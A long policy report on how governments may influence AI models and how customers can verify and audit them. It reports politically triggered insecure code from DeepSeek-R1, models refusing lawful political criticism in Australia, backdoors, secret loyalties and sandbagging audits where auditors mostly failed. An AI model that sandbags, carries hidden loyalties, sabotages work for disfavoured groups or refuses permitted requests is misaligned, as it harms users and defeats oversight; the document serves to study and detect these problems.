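The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. One test measured how often answers agreed with false or misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models did.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the absolute rates behind that ratio as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2% to 3% for the American models. An English-speaking user of DeepSeek V3.1 would therefore encounter only a few more of these talking points per hundred answers than a user of the American models.

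CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Someone in Toronto using Kimi in Chinese would get much more of the party's line than a neighbour using it in English.

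Other testers have found less variation between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes nearly identical results from three Chinese chatbots in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. RSF tested different models with different questions, so both results may be right. A buyer should test the exact version it plans to use, in its own language.

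CAISI has an interest in the outcome because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates". CAISI's interest doesn't make its numbers wrong, and independent academics have found the same general pattern. But CAISI published no equivalent score for the US government's talking points, so its test could find only one country's influence. Its May 2026 evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but includes no censorship results.

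#### Slant without refusal

Removing a model's refusals may leave its slant in place. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found official Chinese narratives in models from all ten. It also cites "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek that answered forbidden questions but kept the official framing. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the work. The study is qualitative, so it shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

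Most tests also cover only text. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, showed Chinese models 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several layers of the systems. A ministry that uses an assistant to summarise photographs or scanned documents would need to test it on images too.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The most worrying result for ordinary business users is that R1 wrote insecure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of R1's published weights, run outside DeepSeek's service so that no external filter could interfere. The researchers gave R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. They used 121 combinations and sent each prompt five times, producing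 30,250 answers per model.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any of the added details, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. With 250 answers per combination, that is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. Lawfare gives a baseline of 16% for a Western open-weight model, so R1's rate was fairly normal without the political references.

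The pattern supports CrowdStrike's view that deliberate sabotage of the Chinese government's opponents is unlikely. A saboteur would probably want a more reliable effect than eight extra flawed programs in a hundred. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which would alert the customer.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one subject makes it behave badly on others. R1 may have learned negative associations with certain groups and then done less careful work for them.

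Some of the effect may also come from how the researchers measured it. An AI judge scored the code. When CrowdStrike checked the judge against a person on 85 answers, it was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. The most striking of 121 combinations will tend to look worse than it is, because chance helps put it at the top. Another laboratory could settle much of this by repeating the Tibet tests with new tasks and human reviewers.

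DeepSeek made a smaller model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that it often had even stronger biases than R1. Meta, an American company, did Llama's original training, so Chinese text in R1's early training can't directly explain the smaller model's behaviour. The smaller model seems to have picked up the bias from R1's answers.

### State media in training data

A government can also influence a model without giving the company an order. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process through six linked studies, mostly about China.

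The researchers first searched a public collection of training text for passages that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24% for some keywords. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that filtered out those sites would still keep most of this material.

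Commercial models were evidently trained on such text too. When the researchers gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it correctly between 3% and almost 10% of the time.

To test whether the text changes a model's opinions, the team trained Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, on different sets of documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese state-controlled news on the same events had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripting itself matters.

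They then put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine human judges, who didn't know which answer was which, picked GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. The last study compared 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more prompts in its own language produced flattering answers about its government.

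None of this required Anthropic or OpenAI to cooperate with anyone, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they train their models, so the Llama experiment only approximates what happens in practice. The comparison between countries also shows only a correlation. Still, the six studies are consistent with one another, and the team repeated three of them on newer models with the same results.

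A ministry can reduce this kind of influence somewhat by asking sensitive questions in more than one language, but it can't avoid it by choosing a provider in a democracy.

### American influence

Researchers have closely studied the opinions Western models express, but they have done much less to separate the US government's influence on a model from other American influences.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and educated Americans. David Rozado gave 24 conversational models 11 political tests in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) and mostly got left-of-centre results. He did not find this in models that had not yet been through later training, so that training probably contributed. Companies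 choose the example answers used in it and the people who rate answers, so these leanings could arise without any government involvement. The current US administration objects to them, so it is unlikely to have caused them.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues used questions from international surveys and found that a model's default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question didn't reliably bring the answer closer to the views of people who speak that language. A user in Jakarta may therefore get answers in Indonesian that reflect roughly American assumptions.

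American companies' own tests don't cover this well. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on its test of political even-handedness (cited in Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). That test mostly compares responses to opposing sides in American politics, so a model could treat Democrats and Republicans equally and still favour the United States in a trade dispute.

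#### Other countries' speech laws in American models

American models sometimes apply authoritarian countries' speech rules to people who live elsewhere. Osmonbekov reports on tests by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions. The researchers asked ten commercial models, including at least one from DeepSeek, to write political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. The researchers were in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

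Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand or Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. Five requests per leader is a small sample for judging any single model.

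The aim may have been to protect users from arrest, or the models' makers may have trained them to be careful about the law. There is no evidence that Thailand asked for this. Even so, an Australian gets less help criticising the Thai king than criticising the British one.

Other studies suggest that this sort of caution isn't confined to Chinese models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in the six official UN languages. They found some refusals or omissions across the models, mostly suited to each provider's home audience. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) finds that both Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly harmless political content, and that the country in question made no difference. The latter finding conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results, but the two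 studies used different prompts, so the disagreement is unresolved.

#### The order against "woke" AI

The clearest American attempt to influence models' values is Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. First, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Second, they should be politically neutral and not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

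In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. Agencies can ask for more detail about training, hidden instructions and filters, but the order discourages demands for the weights. A vendor that breaks the terms and won't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

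The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't require a company to change the model it sells in Arvenia. In the terms used earlier, the order is mostly leverage. It would affect foreign users only if a company retrained its main model instead of adding instructions for federal accounts. The order's wording also gives officials considerable room to decide which views count as dogma and which as truth.

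No published study appears to have measured whether the order changed the answers foreign users get. A study could put the same questions to versions of each model from before and after July 2025, covering both issues the order names and issues it doesn't. It would need to include companies that don't sell to the US government for comparison, since all AI companies retrain their models often and for many reasons. If answers changed only for federal suppliers' models, and only on the named issues, the order would be a plausible cause, though a company might also have made the change to please the administration or its own customers.

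### What the companies say a model should do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents on how their models should treat conflicting instructions. Anthropic released the current form of its constitution in January 2026. OpenAI regularly revises its Model Spec, and the table uses the December 2025 version. OpenAI calls a business that builds on its model a "developer", while Anthropic calls it an "operator".

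| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions come first? | Anthropic, then operators, then users, as a rough order with exceptions | Fixed top-level rules, then OpenAI's system messages, then developers, then users |
| Can the company order anything? | No. Claude should refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic | OpenAI's system messages can't override the top-level rules |
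| What makes an instruction illegitimate? | Among other things, bypassing Anthropic's official processes or helping someone seize power unfairly | Conflict with a higher rule, including limits on illegal activity |
| Are there local versions? | One text for all general-purpose models, which operators can adapt | Allowed, but they can override only the lowest-level rules, except to comply with law |

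Covertly weakening the Arvenian ministry's drafts would violate both documents. The constitution lets an operator restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests. The Model Spec instructs the model not to steer users towards an agenda, including by leaving out certain viewpoints.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are much less clear about lawful government orders. Under the constitution, Claude should judge a use of power by whether the process is fair, whether it is open and whether anyone can hold the powerful to account. Secrecy would count against an order. But if Anthropic's management decided through its normal procedures to comply, Claude might have no way to know that a government was involved. The Model Spec requires compliance with applicable law without explaining whose law applies when two countries disagree. Its exception for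 legal compliance could also let a state obtain changes to the local version that OpenAI wouldn't otherwise make. OpenAI has promised to tell ChatGPT users when it omits something for legal reasons, but a gag order could forbid that notice.

Documents that describe a model's values are useful to a tester mainly as a standard to test against. They don't bind future management, and models don't always behave as their makers intend. A filter or a switch to another model can also change an answer without involving the documented values. Anthropic also says its constitution doesn't fully fit some specialised models, so a foreign government buying a custom version should ask which rules apply to it.

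### Who should have the last word

#### The developer's state

The best argument for giving the developer's state control is that somebody has to control dangerous technology, and an elected government has a better claim than a company's executives. The home government can also inspect the laboratory and punish the people in charge. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology, and whether the people remain sovereign if the government can use it without limits.

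This argument works much better for stopping a model from helping to make weapons than for deciding what it tells an Arvenian official about tariffs. Arvenians can't vote in the developer's country, and that country's government may be negotiating against them.

#### The user's state

The user's government can claim that people in its territory live under its laws, including those on defamation, elections and medical advice. Most people accept that a foreign newspaper or drug company has to follow local rules. Local control might also correct the American assumptions that Durmus and colleagues measured.

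However, many governments would use it to protect themselves. Colville and colleagues mention cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of those rights. The Thai flyers show what can happen even when the state hasn't asked. Most countries also lack the means to exercise much control. Froman doubts that countries without leading AI companies can achieve real independence because, by his figures, the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

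#### The user

The case for serving the user is that an assistant acts on the user's behalf, as a lawyer or translator does. People tell it things they wouldn't tell an opponent, and its advice is worth little if it secretly serves an opponent. This argument best protects dissidents, and it also suits a ministry that only wants competent drafts.

Users can't decide everything a model does, because some want help hurting other people. It is also sometimes unclear who counts as the user. When a ministry employee types a question, the ministry pays for the answer and may reasonably forbid some uses. For this reason, both companies' documents rank the paying business above the person typing.

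#### Dividing the authority

These claims conflict less if each applies to a different kind of decision. The developer's state could forbid help with seriously dangerous activities, the user's state could set public rules for its own territory, and users could decide everything else, including whose side the assistant takes in a negotiation. Both governments would have to act openly so users could find another provider or challenge the rules.

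Some cases would still be hard. The June ban on Anthropic's models was public and concerned a serious danger, but foreigners had no say in it and disagreed about whether the danger was real. A government that believes it is entitled to spy on foreign ministries won't accept that it must leave their AI assistants alone. In practice the company often decides, because it controls the model and chooses which demands to resist.

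## Checking that the model served is the one declared

Measuring a model's values is of little use if the provider replaces the model a week later. A customer who sees only the answers can't inspect the weights or the hidden instructions, but can record how the model behaves now and test later whether its behavior has changed. This costs little and catches many changes, but it can easily miss one that affects few answers. Better checks need the provider's cooperation.

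### Recording a reference

The reference is a set of answers that the customer believes came from the declared model. For an open-weight model, the customer can produce these answers by running the published weights on a machine it controls. For a closed model, the customer usually has to save the provider's early answers, so a later test can show that the model has changed since those answers were saved, but not that the provider was serving the declared model at the start.

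The Arvenian ministry could write 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each. Some prompts should concern grain tariffs and others should be unrelated to trade, because a filter on tariffs might not affect answers on other subjects. All of them should look like the ministry's normal work, because a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

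The ministry should save each full request along with the date, account, region, model version and settings, especially the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). Some providers also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, and these are worth saving too.

Asking the model to identify itself doesn't work. Cai and colleagues found that models gave correct technical details about themselves less than 5% of the time, and that a hidden instruction could often make them claim to be a different company's model.

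### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers.

1. Send the same prompts again with the same settings, and collect as many answers as before.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token.
3. Average this count over pairs of old answers, over pairs of new answers, and over pairs with one of each.
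4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. If the model hasn't changed, the result should be close to zero.
5. Mix the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits score as high as the real one, treat the model as changed.

Suppose the ministry asks for four words of advice and collects three answers in May and three in June.

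| May | June |
|---|---|
| raise the tariff now | keep the tariff low |
| raise the tariff slowly | keep the tariff now |
| raise the duty now | keep the duty low |

If each word counts as a token, two May answers match in 2.67 positions on average, and so do two June answers. A May answer and a June answer match in 1.78 positions on average. The score is 2.67 + 2.67 − 2 × 1.78, or about 1.78.

There are ten ways to split six answers into two groups of three. The real split scores highest, but one in ten is 10%, so even this obvious change doesn't pass the 5% threshold. With ten answers on each side there are 92,378 possible splits, so a real difference can pass the threshold.

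In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across changes such as watermarking the text or compressing the weights. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which most customers wouldn't mind. The test also detected further training on computer code more than half the time, even though its prompts had nothing to do with code. A change to the weights therefore tends to be detectable well outside the subject it was meant to affect.

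In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, each being one model offered by one company, from nine companies selling access to four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by about as much as an entirely different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Saving money is a more likely reason than sabotage, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed anything that would alter the answers. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

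The test is less reliable when the provider substitutes only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original, the test did no better than chance if a fifth came from the compressed one. It also performed poorly on smaller models, even when every answer came from the compressed version, so the ministry shouldn't count on a 77% detection rate for its own model.

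A ministry that tests an unchanged model every week at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a year. At the 1% level, it would get about one every two years but miss more real changes. In either case, it should repeat the test with fresh answers before accusing anyone.

### Newer tests

#### Token probabilities

A much cheaper test works when the provider returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeat this several times, average each candidate's log probability and compare the results with earlier averages. As before, random shuffling shows how big a difference chance could produce.

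They tried three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

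The log-probability test could detect a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of training that adds a small set of extra weights. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. In Cai and colleagues' March 2025 survey, OpenAI offered them but Anthropic didn't.

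#### Near-ties

A follow-up method works from text alone. At very low temperature, a model nearly always outputs the token with the highest score, so a small change to the model usually has no visible effect unless the prompt leaves two tokens almost tied. If their scores differ by *d* and the temperature is *T*, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring token are e^(*d*/*T*) to 1. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each appear half the time, but raising one score by 0.02 makes that token appear 88% of the time.

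*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those whose first output token varies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. Monitoring with these prompts costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

#### Narrow changes and mixed answers

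Tests that send the letter "x" or random inputs are good for detecting changes to the weights. They should often reveal a new hidden instruction too, since that instruction is included with every request. They wouldn't reveal a filter that acts only on questions about tariffs. The ministry could therefore run one of these cheap tests every day and Model Equality Testing on its own tariff questions every month.

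*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for detecting providers that use a different model for only some answers. The test uses few queries, and its prompts look like normal traffic. It ranks each answer among many answers from a trusted copy of the declared model. If the provider is serving that model, its answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test needs a copy of the weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use it.

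Researchers already use these methods to investigate resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Model Equality Testing to three "shadow" services that claim to resell well-known models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own models. According to the study, passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

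### Checks that need the provider's help

#### Attestation

When a server with secure hardware starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the software changes. The customer sends a random number so that an old reply can't be reused, and the chip signs the number and the hash with a key certified by the chip's maker. The customer then compares the hash with the one it expected.

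Cai and colleagues measured how much attested hardware slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model produced about 3% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at a time, and 15% fewer when handling one. A busy provider handles many requests at once, so it could easily tolerate the slowdown.

Knowing which hash to expect is harder. The provider would have to publish hashes of its weights and let outsiders inspect its serving software, and most companies treat both as trade secrets. A customer that runs the model on its own machines, as the Pentagon does with Claude, needs much less of this disclosure.

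Attestation also offers weaker protection against someone with physical access to the server, such as the provider. In October 2025, American researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with those keys could forge attestations.

#### Public software logs

A transparency log is a public list of software releases that the company can add to but can't secretly edit. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records every production release in the log and publishes the software so researchers can examine it. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers that attest to running a logged release can read it.

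Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. This makes it hard to send one person's requests to an altered server.

A log like this would make a secret alteration order much harder to carry out. The company would have to list the altered release in the log, where researchers might find the change, or leave it out, in which case users' devices would not send it any data.

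Running a log costs little, but the AI provider has to give up a lot of secrecy. The log would need to include the weights, hidden instructions and classifiers, which may change several times a week. For secret weights, the log could show only that something had changed. Customers would also have to compare their copies of the log, in case the provider showed one of them a false version.

#### Recomputing some answers

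A trusted party with the weights can rerun a sample of requests and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) shows that more than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest. The method detected 4-bit compression of the weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The trusted party needs to know the random numbers the provider used to choose tokens, unless the customer sets the temperature to zero.

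A checker that reruns 1% of requests needs roughly 1% as much computing power as the service itself. If the check on each answer is reliable, a modest sample is enough to catch a change unless it is very rare. For example, if 1% of answers come from the wrong model, checking 300 random answers will find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

The provider can make this check easier by supplying compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, as *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The checker still needs the model's weights. If the model is closed, the checker would have to be an outside auditor that both the provider and the foreign customer trust, such as a national testing institute.

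#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a provider's calculation without having the weights or trusting a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and ties the provider to one set of weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a given output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this without revealing the weights. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 for a 400-billion-parameter Llama model. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

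The table compares FlashProve with a rival system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The overhead figures for FlashProve come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two overheads use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion |
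| Work compared with normal use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on a single CPU core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of tokens | No | Yes |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is affordable for an important document but not for every chat. A provider could instead agree to prove a few answers that the customer picks afterwards. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the provider's computing bill.

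Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which sometimes chooses a different token from the ordinary version. Solberg reports that the two versions differ at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions for FlashProve and about 14% for Sable. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to match its answers. Solberg also reports that FlashProve proves only one token per request by default, and that a reply the provider cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

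*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the whole-number version by proving random pieces of the calculation as the provider normally runs it. The provider also commits to its hidden instructions, so if it added a sentence for one ministry, they would no longer match the commitment. But the design is meant to catch providers that cut costs. Under the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

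Methods that need less computation give up some of these guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older proof, but it replaces cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how much different models' internal values differ. *Maverick* (2026), a checking method unrelated to the Llama model of that name, adds no work for the server. The customer's computer checks each large multiplication against small random summaries of the weights, and needs to store only 3.3 GB for a 400 GB open-weight model.

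### How the checks fail

Most alarms will come from ordinary updates. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. An update normally reaches every account at about the same time and changes responses to unrelated prompts as well. If only the answers to the tariff questions have changed, or the changes appear only on the ministry's account, an update is a less likely explanation.

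Faults can also look like tampering, and tests can miss them. Chauvin and colleagues recount that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing failed even at a higher share, one-fifth, so a customer relying on that test might well have noticed nothing.

Hardware causes smaller differences. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server keeps changing how it groups requests, which changes the order. *MarginGate* (2026) shows that these rounding differences rarely change a token, and mostly when two tokens were nearly tied. However, one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token has a 98% chance of matching, a 200-token answer has less than a 2% chance of matching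 all the way through. This is why Cai and colleagues never got an exact match in 100 attempts. *DiFR* finds that nearly all tokens match when the checker follows the provider's text token by token.

Hardware noise therefore shows up as scattered changes at near-ties, with no consistent direction. The ministry can measure this noise by testing at several times of day before drawing conclusions. Running the model in a deterministic mode removes most of it, and *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now offer such a mode.

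A change to a single account won't appear in tests run from any other account. The ministry should test from the account its officials use, and send the same prompts on the same day from an account that nobody can connect to the ministry. A lasting difference between the two sets of answers would be the clearest sign of targeting that an outsider could get, once the ministry has ruled out different settings, regions and trial versions as the cause. If the ministry relies on attestation, its software has to check the server for every session, because a provider could keep one server running the declared model just for inspections.

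Safety classifiers often run outside the part of the system that the hardware attests or the proof covers. Song excludes external classifiers unless the provider commits to them separately. The attestation can therefore be valid even when a filter blocks the question or sends it to another model. The customer would see more refusals, or more answers without a valid proof, on particular subjects. The customer should count missing proofs as failures and compare how often they occur on tariff questions and on others.

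Attestation is weakest when the chip maker and the provider are subject to the same government. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies. According to Song, attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware. If the US government obtained those keys, it could help an American provider sign a false statement indistinguishable from a real one. Only a conflict with another check, such as a recomputation that doesn't match, would reveal the forgery. Nothing public shows that this has happened. A ministry worried about it would be safer relying on proofs or recomputation, because neither needs a signature from the chip maker.

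### What a pass proves

Passing a statistical test shows only that the customer found no difference in the answers it sampled. Attestation, recomputation and proofs can establish more directly that the declared model produced an answer, within the limits of each method. These methods are useful to auditors as well as customers because, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out, auditors could use them to tell whether the model now running is the one that outside evaluators tested.

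None of these checks shows that the model was free of tampering when it was declared. If Belmark made the company put a backdoor into the weights in March, and the company published the hash of those weights in April, every later check could pass. The ministry would then have good evidence that it was using the declared model, but it would have to search the weights themselves to find the backdoor.

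## Searching a model for a hidden alteration

No test available to outsiders can prove that a model has no backdoor, but a test that finds none is some evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on whether the tester has the model's weights and knows roughly what to look for.

### How many prompts a random search needs

If a model misbehaves on a fraction *f* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss the behaviour is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A tester needs about 3/*f* prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, the exact number is 2,995, which a customer could send in an afternoon.

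By the same arithmetic, a tester who finds nothing in 30,000 prompts can be 95% confident that the behaviour affects fewer than one in 10,000 prompts of the kind tested.

The fraction of prompts that show the effect depends heavily on where the prompts come from. If Belmark had an assistant altered to weaken tariff advice whenever a prompt named the Arvenian ministry, the effect might appear in most of the ministry's own drafts but never in a million prompts from other people. The ministry should therefore test its own drafts with and without its name in them.

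Random testing is impractical when a backdoor's trigger, the condition that switches it on, is both rare and unknown. If the trigger is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^16 possible sequences. Someone trying 1,000 random sequences a second would need about 950,000 years for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. Real triggers are often less exact. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger, sometimes a single token, can be enough to activate the backdoor.

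Other conditions have no fixed wording. To find out whether a model secretly favours someone, a tester might have to try every plausible beneficiary with every plausible condition. Testing 200 beneficiaries with 500 conditions, at 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes this kind of exhaustive search as too expensive even for a moderately broad list.

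The tester also has to recognise the behaviour. A tariff paper that omits the best argument looks like any other mediocre draft. If an alteration only makes errors more frequent, as when political references in prompts made DeepSeek-R1 write insecure code more often, the tester can't identify it from one bad answer.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. They studied classifiers, such as a bank's tool for approving loans, which sort inputs into categories.

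Their first result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester is limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. Someone with a secret key can slightly change any input to get the output they want. Without the key, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes, as much of internet security does, that nobody can forge digital signatures.

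In the second result, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't tell the altered model from a clean one. This proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding a pattern hidden in random data, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

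Large language models are much more complicated than either, so the second result doesn't show that a backdoor in one could go undetected in a full inspection of its weights. The first result is more worrying for customers of hosted models, who can only query them. It concerns classifiers, but there is little reason to think a chatbot would be easier to certify from the outside. Neither result implies that backdoors are common or that every backdoor is hard to find.

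A newer theorem, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is more encouraging, though it probably won't help a foreign ministry much. It applies to backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender with the weights can reconstruct the trigger condition from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

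However, this defender already has examples that set the backdoor off, which the ministry would lack. A provider acting for its own government also controls the whole training process, so it can change more than the labels.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest avoiding the search by having the provider prove that it followed an agreed training procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. Such a proof would take considerably more work than the training itself. It is also much harder to arrange when the customer is paying for the provider's expertise as well as its computers, as is normally the case with advanced models.

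### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version that the UK's AI Security Institute ran later. A sandbagging model performs worse than it can, so this is the closest laboratory equivalent of secretly weakening a model. The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

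The three or four auditors had 160 person-hours. They could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

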